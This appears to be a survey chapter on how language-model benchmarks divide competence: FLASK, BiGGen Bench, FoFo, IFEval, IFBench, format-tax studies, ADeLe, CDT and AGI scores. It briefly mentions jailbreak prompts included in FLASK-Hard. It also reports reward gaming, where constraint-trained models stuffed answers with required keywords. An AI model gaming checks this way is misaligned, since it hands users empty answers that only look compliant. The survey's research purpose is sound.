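FLASK's twelve skills include both demands of a task and qualities of an answer. Factuality and Commonsense Understanding are mainly task demands, since only some instructions need factual knowledge. Readability and Conciseness are qualities that every answer has to some degree. Picking the skills that an item "needs" therefore works well for task demands but is awkward for answer qualities.

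When Ye and colleagues let GPT-4 choose any number of skills for each instruction, it assigned near-universal skills such as Readability to most instructions. They wanted to test each skill on instructions that require it. Readability, for example, matters more in a LinkedIn profile than in the solution to a logic problem. They found that a limit of three skills per instruction kept Readability from appearing everywhere without leaving it out where it mattered.

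Requiring exactly three skills per item has drawbacks. A model's conciseness score comes only from items where GPT-4 ranked Conciseness in the top three, so long-winded answers to other items don't lower it. "What is 2 plus 3?" would need three labels, although Logical Correctness alone seems enough, and two skills would go unscored on an item that needs five. Sugawara and Aizawa's reading questions, by contrast, could be labeled with any number of skills, including none.

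Higher scores on some skills can also come with lower scores on others. Across twelve models, those with longer average answers tended to score higher for Completeness (a correlation of 0.737) and Insightfulness (0.763) but lower for Conciseness (−0.725). Length was only weakly correlated with Logical Correctness (0.147). A developer who trained a model to write longer answers could therefore raise some of its FLASK scores and lower another without changing how well it reasons.

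Metacognition labels can become outdated because they depend on what GPT-4 could do in 2023. Ye and colleagues assigned the skill only to questions about the future and questions that need something other than text, such as "Do you like the taste of pizza?" If a question needs an ability that GPT-4 lacked but a later model has, the later model may be right to answer it even though GPT-4 was right to decline.

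GPT-4 was also one of the models tested. It wrote some of the reference answers, scored every model's answers, including its own, and came first on ten of the twelve skills. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that judge models tend to give higher scores to long answers and to writing that resembles their own, so GPT-4's lead is the least trustworthy result in the comparison. Human scoring also had weaknesses, since the students tended to avoid extreme scores, could get tired, and scored only four models.

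FLASK covers only text instructions in English, each with a single reply and no worked examples in the prompt. It therefore can't test whether a model keeps track of a long conversation or writes well in Korean. FLASK has no separate skill for following a format, though Comprehension could cover a request for a table. Ye and colleagues expected that new abilities might require a different set of categories.

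### FLASK-Hard

FLASK-Hard is a subset of 89 level 5 items that have reference answers. The largest group is nine chess problems that ask for checkmate in one move, which suggests that items labeled "expert knowledge" didn't always test knowledge. Other items come from MMLU, from a set of questions about mathematical and scientific theorems, and from a collection of prompts written to get around models' safety rules.

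All the models scored lower for logic and knowledge on these items than on the whole benchmark. GPT-4's score for Logical Correctness fell from 4.22 to 3.00, and the score for Google's Bard fell from 3.48 to 1.70. But there are so few items that one unusual answer can shift a skill's average considerably. The published averages for Readability and Harmlessness are consistent with 12 items each. If so, changing one score from 5 to 1 would lower the average by a third of a point.

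Ye and colleagues also gave each hard item its own rubric. They broke the instruction into smaller questions, checked these by hand, and had the judge score the answer from 1 to 5 on each one. Scores were lower overall, which they attribute to the more specific requirements. The scale may also lower scores, because an answer as good as the reference gets 4 and only a better one gets 5. A chess problem with one winning move, for example, probably has no answer better than the reference.

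The item-specific rubrics made scoring more robust to changes in answer length. GPT-3.5 rewrote its answers to be longer without changing their content, and GPT-4 scored both versions. GPT-4 gave both versions the same score most often with item-specific rubrics, less often with the ordinary skill rubrics, and least often with a single overall score. The comparison left out Completeness and Conciseness, which should depend on length. Writing and checking the smaller questions in the item-specific rubrics took extra work, so Ye and colleagues did not extend them to the whole benchmark.

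### A rubric for every item

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *The BIGGEN BENCH*, did give every item its own rubric. The team included several of FLASK's authors. BiGGen Bench has 765 items in 77 tasks, grouped under nine capabilities:

- instruction following
- grounding, or keeping to the supplied context
- planning
- reasoning
- refinement, or improving an earlier answer
- safety
- theory of mind, or working out what other people think and feel
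- tool usage
- multilingualism

FLASK collected existing items and then identified the skills they require. Kim and colleagues instead began with the capabilities, designed tasks for each one, and wrote 385 items by hand. They used GPT-4 to generate about as many more from these examples, and co-authors checked items they had not written.

Each BiGGen rubric has a question about the answer and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5. One rubric, for example, checks whether the answer predicts that Emma will cite Max's earlier experience to stop him from breaking a castle. FLASK's general definition of Commonsense Understanding could not be that precise. But each BiGGen item belongs to one capability and gets one score, so the benchmark, unlike FLASK, does not separate an answer's accuracy from its clarity. The capability names have less influence on the scoring because each item's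 rubric defines what counts as a good answer, so two items labelled "planning" may reward quite different things.

Kim and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the same answers. Item-specific rubrics agreed best with human scores, and FLASK's skill rubrics did worse than broad criteria such as helpfulness, which contradicts FLASK's result. Kim and colleagues suggest that FLASK's criteria worked better on FLASK because they were matched to items they naturally suited, whereas BiGGen's rubrics were written to fit its existing items.

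Each benchmark may have favoured its own scoring method. FLASK's students scored answers by skill, which gave judges that did the same an advantage over judges that gave a single score. If BiGGen's human graders used the item-specific rubrics, a judge model with the same rubrics would have had a similar advantage. So the two results are better evidence that judges agree with people when both use the same criteria than that any one level of detail in scoring is best.

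Agreement between the best single judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and human scores also varied by capability. The correlation averaged 0.623, ranging from 0.478 for theory of mind to 0.718 for grounding. The results for 103 models from 2024 and earlier partly resemble FLASK's. The gap between open and commercial models was smallest in safety and instruction following, larger in reasoning, and largest in multilingualism, which FLASK does not test.

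*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) still uses a version of BiGGen's scoring method. In this version, the judge must explain its reasoning before giving a score and may not mark down a valid answer just because its wording differs from the reference.

Many newer rubrics replace the five-point scale with a checklist. In an example from *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), a medical answer either meets or fails the requirement to include the acetaminophen dose for a user who weighs 50 kg. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that checklists are easy to add up but coarse. It describes rubrics with several levels, the kind that FLASK and BiGGen Bench use, as a compromise between telling answers apart and keeping scores well calibrated.

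Both kinds are expensive because experts have to write a rubric for every new item. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write the criteria for each writing request. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) turns rubrics into short computer programs, which can score answers without a judge model and ran 192 times faster on average.

A rubric written by a model can look sound and still reward the wrong things. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* tests this by revising answers until they pass a generated rubric, then scoring them with one written by experts. Rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, were moderately similar in meaning to the experts' rubrics, and their scores correlated moderately with the experts' scores. But revising answers to satisfy the generated rubrics did not raise the expert scores.

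## Is following a format a separate ability, as FoFo says?

Unlike FLASK, FoFo tests only format-following. Xia and colleagues distinguish this from content-following, which means giving a good answer. They class MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as tests of content-following because the judge models rate answers to open questions without explicitly checking format. After comparing scores on the three benchmarks in 2024, they concluded that a model's format-following is independent of the quality of its content.

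### From lines of work to prompts

Experts listed kinds of work that AI agents might help with, such as medical diagnostics and web design. GPT-4 extended the list and grouped it into domains. The experts then reviewed the result and had GPT-4 replace whatever did not fit. The final list has ten domains, each with five subdomains.

GPT-4 next proposed five text formats for each subdomain, leaving out generic ones. After experts had removed or regenerated the poor suggestions, the team added five formats that any field might use: JSON, XML, CSV, Markdown and YAML. FoFo has 248 formats. Some are established standards, such as MathML for mathematical notation. Others, such as "Manufacturing Reports Format", are little more than names, so GPT-4 had to supply the rules when it wrote the prompts. The list also includes Python files, blog posts and press releases, which involve much more than layout.

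GPT-4 wrote FoFo's prompts, and experts edited, removed or regenerated them, leaving 494. They average 2,908 characters, about a page of text. Generating them cost roughly $25, and scoring one model on them costs about $40.

GPT-4 also judges the answers. It reads the prompt and the answer, gives its reasons, and marks the format 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. An answer that misses even one requirement gets a 0. A model's FoFo score is the percentage of its answers marked 1.

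This all-or-nothing rule can turn a small difference between models into a large gap in scores. If a prompt has 20 requirements and a model meets each independently with probability p, it passes with probability p²⁰, which is 36% if p is 0.95 and 67% if p is 0.98. Real failures probably cluster on the same answers, which would weaken the effect, but a 30-point gap on FoFo doesn't necessarily mean that one model breaks format requirements far more often than another.

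### What the prescription prompt tests

One FoFo prompt asks for a prescription for a 55-year-old with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure. Its layout rules require a table of drugs, bulleted lifestyle advice, and separate labelled sections for lab tests and refills.

Other requirements concern content. The answer has to include "at least three recommendations relevant to the diagnosis", any lab tests needed before the next visit, and the strength and dosage of each drug. A model should fail if it writes only two recommendations, even sensible ones in perfect bullet points, or if it writes three irrelevant ones. A judge needs some medical knowledge to tell whether a recommendation is relevant.

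Xia and colleagues reproduce a GPT-4 verdict that shows the same mixture. The prompt asked for a customer service chat about a software problem, and GPT-4 failed the answer for five reasons. The first concerned format, because the model had copied the placeholder for the date and time instead of filling it in. The other four were a wrong software name, no polite closing, no advanced workaround, and no check that the customer was satisfied. The prompt also lists clarity and brevity as format requirements, but FLASK would score them as Readability and Conciseness.

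Annotators sorted the failures of one model, Mistral 7B Instruct, into three groups. Two were format errors, either broken data structures or missed details such as writing "40 years" where the prompt wanted the number 40. Responses in the third group left out sections, including data analyses and theoretical discussions, and this problem was most pronounced with scientific prompts. FoFo scores therefore reflect completeness and some subject knowledge as well as format-following. A purer test of format might be less closely related to chat benchmarks than FoFo is.

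### The scores in 2024

Xia and colleagues tested 13 models, all now old. These eight show the pattern behind their claim:

| Model | FoFo (% passed) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat V3.2-super | 31.22 | 7.19 | 89.50 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 45.44 | 6.27 | 71.37 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 46.91 | 6.84 | 92.78 |
| WizardLM 13B V1.2 | 63.54 | 7.20 | 89.17 |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | 64.12 | 7.34 | 90.60 |
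| Gemini Pro | 80.25 | – | 79.66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.66 | 8.32 | 93.42 |
| GPT-4 | 91.17 | 9.18 | 95.28 |

OpenChat and WizardLM V1.2 score almost the same on both chat benchmarks, but WizardLM passed twice as many FoFo prompts. That difference is too large to be due to chance, because the standard error of the gap is only about 3 points. Llama 2 7B also did much better than OpenChat on FoFo despite lower chat scores. Every closed model passed at least 80% of the prompts, and no open model reached 65%.

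The evidence on individual domains is weaker. Models with similar total scores, such as Mistral and Llama 2 7B, scored unevenly across domains, and Xia and colleagues inferred from this that format-following does not carry over from one domain to another. But FoFo has only 494 prompts, or about 49 per domain. For two models that each pass about 46%, the gap between them in a single domain has a standard error of about 10 points, so it would have to exceed about 20 points to be convincing.

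### Are FoFo scores independent of chat scores?

If format-following were independent of content quality, FoFo scores would barely correlate with chat scores. Xia and colleagues compare rankings and pick out pairs of models but do not report a correlation. Calculated from their published scores, the Pearson correlation between FoFo and MT-Bench is about 0.82 for the eleven models that have both scores, and about 0.45 for the nine open models alone.

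The two correlations differ because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score far above the other models on both benchmarks, so including them raises the correlation. Neither figure is precise. With nine models, a conventional 95% interval around 0.45 runs from about −0.3 to 0.86, and this is probably too narrow because six of the nine are pairs of versions from the same three families. The data neither rule out nor establish independence among open models.

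AlpacaEval provides a useful comparison. If it and MT-Bench both measure content-following, they should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with FoFo. Ten models have all three scores, which gives these recalculated correlations:

| Pair of benchmarks | All ten models | The eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench and AlpacaEval | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| FoFo and MT-Bench | 0.84 | 0.51 |
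| FoFo and AlpacaEval | 0.51 | 0.18 |

If following a format were a separate ability, MT-Bench should agree better with the other chat benchmark than with FoFo. This holds among the open models, but across all ten models MT-Bench agrees better with FoFo. The data therefore suggest that format-following is partly separate from general ability. Models that are better overall tend to follow formats better too, but format-following can vary a great deal among models of similar quality.

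Xia and colleagues suggest that open models may need training specifically on formats, in addition to ordinary instruction tuning. The gap between OpenChat and WizardLM is consistent with this, although nobody varied the training to test it.

### How far off was the judge?

Five human experts checked 100 of GPT-4's verdicts on Mistral's answers and disagreed with 16. In all 16 cases GPT-4 had passed an answer that should have failed. It sometimes missed that an answer had left out content, such as an address or a required section.

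To correct for GPT-4's wrong passes, Xia and colleagues multiply Mistral's score of 46.91% by 0.84 and get 39.4%. That would be right if all 100 sampled verdicts had been passes, 16 of them wrong, but they describe the sample as random. If it included both passes and failures, about 47 of the 100 answers would have passed. Removing the 16 wrong passes would give a corrected score of about 31%, and GPT-4 would have been wrong about roughly one in three of the answers it passed.

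The 31% estimate is rough, because another sample of 100 could easily have contained 9 or 23 errors. Xia and colleagues also suggest that the other models' scores are about 16% too high, but they checked only Mistral. GPT-4 may have wrongly passed fewer answers from a model that made fewer mistakes. If GPT-4's error rate varied between models, the rankings and correlations above could change.

### Other ways to define format

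A program can check whether a response follows some instructions, without a judge model. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 such instructions, including "write in more than 400 words". It sorts the instructions into nine groups. The "detectable format" group covers bullet points, titles, highlighted passages and JSON, while length, capital letters and punctuation have their own groups.

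Checks by program are consistent, but they can be too literal. If a model is told to end an email with a set phrase and puts the phrase in bold, the added asterisks make a simple match fail. IFEval therefore has a second, looser score, which also accepts an answer if it passes after the program removes the asterisks, the first line or the last line. This score sometimes accepts answers that break the instruction, for example when removing a line brings an overlong answer under its word limit.

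All-or-nothing scoring also widened the gap between two models on IFEval, even though its prompts contain only one to three instructions, while most of FoFo's contain many requirements. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of IFEval's individual instructions and Google's PaLM 2 S followed 55.76%, a gap of 28 points. When a prompt counted only if the model followed every instruction in it, the gap was 34 points.

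In *FollowBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) divide constraints into content, situation, style, format and example, plus a mixed category. They add constraints to an instruction one at a time, up to five. For example, an answer to "Why can I see the moon during the day?" must first be a table, then also keep each explanation to 20 words. *FollowBench* counts both constraints as format, although IFEval would class a word limit as length. GPT-4 satisfied every constraint in 84.7% of cases with one constraint and 61.9% with five.

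Jiang and colleagues compare models' FollowBench scores with their scores on other benchmarks and argue that instruction-following offers an additional view of a model. Their figures show the same pattern as FoFo's. The correlation between FollowBench and MMLU, recalculated from their table, is 0.93 across eight models but only 0.51 across the six open ones.

IFBench appeared in 2025, when even small models were scoring above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained models too narrowly on IFEval's 25 instructions, and wrote 58 new ones in seven groups: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, custom and copy. Leading models at the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Artificial Analysis lists IFBench in *All evaluations* among the benchmarks it runs.

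The same requirement can fall into a different category in each scheme:

| Requirement | IFEval | FollowBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in JSON or CSV | Detectable format | Format | Custom |
| A word limit | Length constraints | Format | Count |
| A required keyword | Keywords | Content | Count, words or sentence |

Categories with the same name can also differ in difficulty, so a claim that a model is "good at format" means little without the name of the benchmark. One version of Tülu followed 94.2% of IFEval's format instructions but only 35.2% of IFBench's, which include nesting brackets five levels deep and writing without spaces.

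Some schemes would separate requirements that FoFo combines. InFoBench, as described in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), has separate types for content, linguistic guidelines, style, format and number limits. Under this scheme, "at least three recommendations" could count as a number limit and the bullet points as format. *FireBench* (2026), which covers business software, separates strict output format from ordering, constrained content and calibrated uncertainty. Calibrated uncertainty resembles FLASK's Metacognition, but FireBench treats it as part of following instructions.

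Tests of structured output, such as StructEval and JSONSchemaBench, focus more narrowly on output in a formal language that software can process, for example JSON that fits a given schema (a list of the required fields and their types). Output that passes a schema check can still have the wrong content, such as a prescription with a dangerous dose in the right field.

Xia and colleagues ran five of their models on IFEval's format instructions, which allows a small check on whether FoFo and IFEval measure the same thing. The recalculated correlation between the two is 0.84, compared with 0.88 between FoFo and MT-Bench for the same models. Five models are too few to tell which correlation is higher, so these results give no sign that the two format tests share anything beyond general quality.

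### What happens when developers train for constraints?

Training can show whether one score can rise without the other, while correlations show only which scores tend to go together. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu by reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer that satisfied constraints checked by a program.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
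| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The model became much better at meeting constraints, including types it had not trained on, but its chat score fell by a third. In one extreme example from such training, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required the answer to include certain keywords. The answer was little more than those keywords repeated.

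This is stronger evidence of separation than the FoFo correlations, though only some of the constraints concern format. The model may still have been able to write a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues think the training taught it to put constraints ahead of the task. When they added a reward for general quality, its AlpacaEval 2 score came back up to 31.6. Its IFEval score was 86.1, still five points above where it started, but its IFBench score was only 30.

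### Do format demands make models reason worse?

Even if format-following and reasoning are partly separate, one can interfere with the other. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compares models' free-form answers with their answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The questions cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The format tax is the free-form score minus the formatted score.

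All six open models lost accuracy on average. Of 144 combinations of model, task, format and method, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and four a significant gain. A judge also rated the models' prose lower when they wrote in LaTeX, even after the researchers had removed the markup.

Constrained decoding, in which software blocks any next token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the format, is often suspected of making formatted answers less accurate. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving models the same formatting request with and without it. Accuracy was 61.5% for free-form answers, 57.3% with the request alone, and 55.7% when invalid tokens were also blocked, so most of the loss came from the request. Blocking raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2% without improving reasoning, which shows that format and accuracy scores can diverge widely.

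When a model answered freely and then reformatted its answer, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. Letting models reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering also recovered most of the loss on reasoning tasks, but it did not help with writing.

Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) performed almost as well when the prompt simply requested a format as without one. But with constrained decoding, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell 59 points when the format was XML, because the model filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of solving the problem. Its score rose slightly with JSON, so Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had concentrated on JSON.

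*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that how much accuracy a model loses when it must follow a format depends on its spare capacity. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON. With JSON, GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it reached the limit on answer length before finishing. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when that limit was four times as high.

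Fan also tested whether the long JSON instructions caused the drop. Haiku lost only 8 points when a prompt asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, so most of its loss came from the JSON. Stronger models may also be affected. Claude Opus 4.7, since succeeded by Opus 5, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a difference of only seven of 133 problems.

Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in one study and 36 points in the other. The size of the request may explain much of the difference. Both studies used JSON, but Lee and colleagues asked for only two fields in mathematics, the reasoning and the answer. Fan's instructions ran to 1,774 characters and required the known values, the approach, and a verification of each step, and the problems were harder. Fan cites a 2026 analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios,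 which fits the small effects Fan saw on easy problems.

Spare capacity is hard to measure independently of the format effect it is supposed to explain. Fan defines a model's capability by its accuracy without JSON, but on that measure Haiku and Sonnet were almost equal on hard mathematics, at 88.7% and 89.3%. A benchmark that required Fan's JSON would have put Sonnet 36 points ahead and could have reported the difference as a gap in mathematical reasoning.

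## How do broad schemes divide general competence?

MMLU, FLASK and FoFo each cover one aspect of a language model's abilities. Other schemes try to cover general competence, so their designers must first decide what it includes. HELM lists uses for language models, while most later schemes start from lists of human abilities.

### HELM's grid of uses and measures

HELM is a grid of scenarios and metrics. A scenario is a possible use for a language model, such as summarising news articles or answering questions about a passage. Liang and colleagues chose seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They tried to measure all seven for each of 16 core scenarios, so a reader might learn that a model summarises news accurately but slowly.

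HELM's grid has no row or column for memory or planning. Although HELM includes some separate tests aimed at topics such as reasoning, Fang and colleagues point out that it is organised by scenarios and metrics, not capabilities. This suits a reader whose intended use is in the grid, but someone who wants summaries of leases has to guess whether a model's score for summarising news carries over. A list of abilities should help by recording what the two tasks have in common.

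### Fourteen abilities for people and machines

The most influential list of human abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC. Psychologists gave many tests to large numbers of people and estimated latent factors from the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the theory's three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this structure.

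José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold drew up a different list in 2019, for machines as well as people. They merged CHC's broad abilities with lists from research on animal minds and on AI. The OECD's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* gives the resulting 14:

- memory
- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- attention and search
- planning
- comprehension and expression
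- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- mind modelling and social interaction
- metacognition

The 2019 criterion separates two abilities if a system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one and fail at the other. CHC instead groups abilities by whether people's scores on them rise and fall together. A pocket calculator does arithmetic without understanding a sentence, so quantitative reasoning and comprehension are different abilities under the 2019 criterion, even if they go together in every human population.

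The weakness of this test is that, for almost any two abilities, a system could conceivably have one without the other. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also wanted a manageable number of categories, so the length of their list is partly a matter of convenience. They left out processing speed because they did not consider it a proper ability.

### From ratings to an ability profile

The 14 abilities led to ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), the method that *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses to rate items from 0 to 5. An earlier rubric for the same list recorded only whether a task needed an ability.

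ADeLe adapts seven of the 14 abilities to text-only models and subdivides some of them, giving 11 scales. Another five scales cover areas of knowledge. The last two, Atypicality and Volume, cover things that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere, such as in a textbook. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. A nineteenth rating, Unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so it is 75% for a question with four options.

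Each rubric gives examples for every level. For spatial and physical reasoning, copying text from one document to another is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 is primary-school knowledge and level 5 is graduate knowledge or beyond.

The same item can have very different ratings on different scales. In one psychology test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally isn't looking. Predicting where Sally will look for it may be level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

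GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To measure one of a model's abilities, ADeLe's designers keep only the items on which no other scale has a higher rating. For knowledge of the natural sciences, this left 3,785. The S-shaped curve that they fit to the model's success rates can be written as

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(s(d − a))),

where d is the item's demand level, a is the model's ability (the level at which it succeeds half the time) and s sets how steeply success falls. For Llama-3.1-405B, whose ability was 4.3, an s of 1 would mean success on 79% of level 3 items and 33% of level 5 items.

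An ability score defined this way depends much less on the mix of items than accuracy does. Llama answered 62% of the natural-science items correctly. If someone added 500 copies of every level 5 item, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability score. The score also doesn't change when researchers test other models.

The 2026 *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses a model's profile, its 18 ability scores, to explain why benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning disagree. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of the OlymMATH mathematics benchmark, and 13.3% on the harder half. Its ability scores for quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were all between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K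 item requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning, 1 in logical and 0 in inductive, while items in the harder half of OlymMATH reach 4 or 5.

The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, a science benchmark. This is slightly below its score on easy OlymMATH, even though GPQA demands less reasoning. GPQA also requires specialised scientific knowledge, so comparing the two scores as measures of reasoning would be misleading.

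Across the 15 models in the original study, scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Training models to reason step by step raised their scores for logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, modelling minds, though only about 300 items tested that last ability.

Estimating ability one scale at a time can mislead when a model's abilities are very uneven. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of an item rated 4 for formal sciences and 3 for natural sciences. Suppose a model has abilities of 6 and 1 in these fields and fails the item because it doesn't know the natural science. ADeLe's procedure counts the failure against formal sciences, where the model is strong. It leaves the item out when estimating natural sciences, because the item's formal-science rating is higher.

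In the same analysis of 21 models, the best score above level 5 in every group of scales. ADeLe's items go no higher than level 5, so scores above that are extrapolated from how reliably a model answers items that are easy for it.

### How well does ADeLe predict success?

A reader can make a rough prediction from a model's ability profile, but ADeLe's main accuracy figures come from a random forest trained separately for each model. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. It learns from each item's 19 ratings and whether the model answered correctly, without using the ability scores, and then estimates the probability that the model will succeed on an item the forest hasn't seen.

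The usual measure of such predictions is AUROC. Take one item that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the chance that the program gave the first item the higher probability of success, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. ADeLe's designers compared their program with two others that worked from the text of the question. One was a fine-tuned Llama model, and the other used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

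| Items to predict | ADeLe's ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model did, though training on them took four seconds instead of 300 hours. They did better on unfamiliar tasks, where predictions are more useful. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

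Predictions worsened most for reasoning models. AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. ADeLe's designers attribute this to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the best models, and to benchmarks that cover too few combinations of demands. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the shortage of hard items has probably grown.

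Microsoft's blog post about the method, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This looks like a misreading of AUROC, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for these models on new items from familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

Good predictions show that the ratings capture something about what makes items hard, but they are weaker evidence that competence divides into these 18 parts. In the original study, six of the scales predicted success almost as well as all of them. The *Nature* version reports that none of the other taxonomies tested came close to ADeLe's. Yet the ADeLe Team later wrote that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little, as long as researchers use predictive models to select the dimensions that help.

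### CDT's three tags

*CDT* (Mo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) labels instructions with tags instead of levels. The name stands for cognition (how to do something), domain (what it is about) and task (what to do). Each instruction gets one domain tag, one task tag and up to two cognition tags. The earlier question about a deposit would probably have law as its domain and answering from a supplied text as its task.

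The cognition tags come from the 82 narrow abilities at the bottom level of CHC. Mo and colleagues removed those that concern sight, hearing or specialised knowledge, as well as memory, which they considered less crucial for models than for people. They also added abilities such as breaking a problem into parts, bringing the total to 16. One of these, induction, fitted so many kinds of instructions that they split it into pattern recognition, concept abstraction and hypothesis generation. The final scheme has 18 cognition tags, 33 domains adapted from FLASK's finer list, and 16 tasks, which allow 18 × 33 × 16 = 9,504 combinations.

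Mo and colleagues used the tags to study training data, not to give models a score for each ability. They describe a dataset with two figures:

Coverage = (number of different combinations in the dataset)/9,504

Balance = −Σ p log p

p is the share of the dataset with a given combination, and the sum runs over all the combinations present. Balance is highest when every combination is equally common. Among eight public datasets, those with higher coverage and balance tended to produce models that scored better on AlpacaEval, but some datasets with similar coverage and balance produced very different models. The tags describe only the instructions, and some of these datasets had much better answers for the model to learn from.

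Mo and colleagues also used the tags to choose a fifth of a pool of about 270,000 training examples for Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, they chose examples that covered as many different combinations of tags as possible. In the other, they chose examples whose tags matched those of a particular test.

| Training examples | Average on five general benchmarks | Average on three targeted tests |
|---|---|---|
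| None | 42.0 | 16.7 |
| A random fifth | 42.7 | 43.2 |
| A fifth chosen with InsTag, an earlier tagging method | 43.0 | 44.1 |
| A fifth chosen with CDT | 44.3 | 45.4 |
| The whole pool | 43.8 | 44.9 |

Choosing training data with CDT beat random choice by 1.6 and 2.2 points, and a fifth of the data chosen this way did slightly better than the whole pool. On the general benchmarks, the cognition tags, which are the psychological part of the scheme, scored 43.5 when used alone, about the same as the task tags (43.5) and the domain tags (43.4). The results support using varied labels to choose training data, but they don't show that any cognition tag corresponds to a distinct ability.

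### Matching an educated adult

Two further schemes ask how close a system is to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning roughly an AI as versatile as a person. *A Definition of AGI* defines it as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its ten domains from CHC:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
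- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the AGI scheme's ten domains to a version of CHC with 16 broad abilities, from which the scheme dropped physical and sensory ones such as smell, touch and movement. The scheme also splits CHC's single ability for long-term storage and retrieval into two domains, which separates a model's ability to learn and retain something new from its ability to recall what it knows without making things up.

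Each domain contributes up to 10% to an overall score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for long-term storage. The scheme specifies tasks and lets testers use the best tests available, so it won't go out of date as a fixed set of questions can. But two careful testers could arrive at different scores.

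Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system could score 90% on speed and 0% on long-term storage, and its speed score would still add nine points to the total. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent, however high its total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* changes the average itself. It uses generalised means, which for ten domain scores x₁ to x₁₀ have the form

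AGIₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p).

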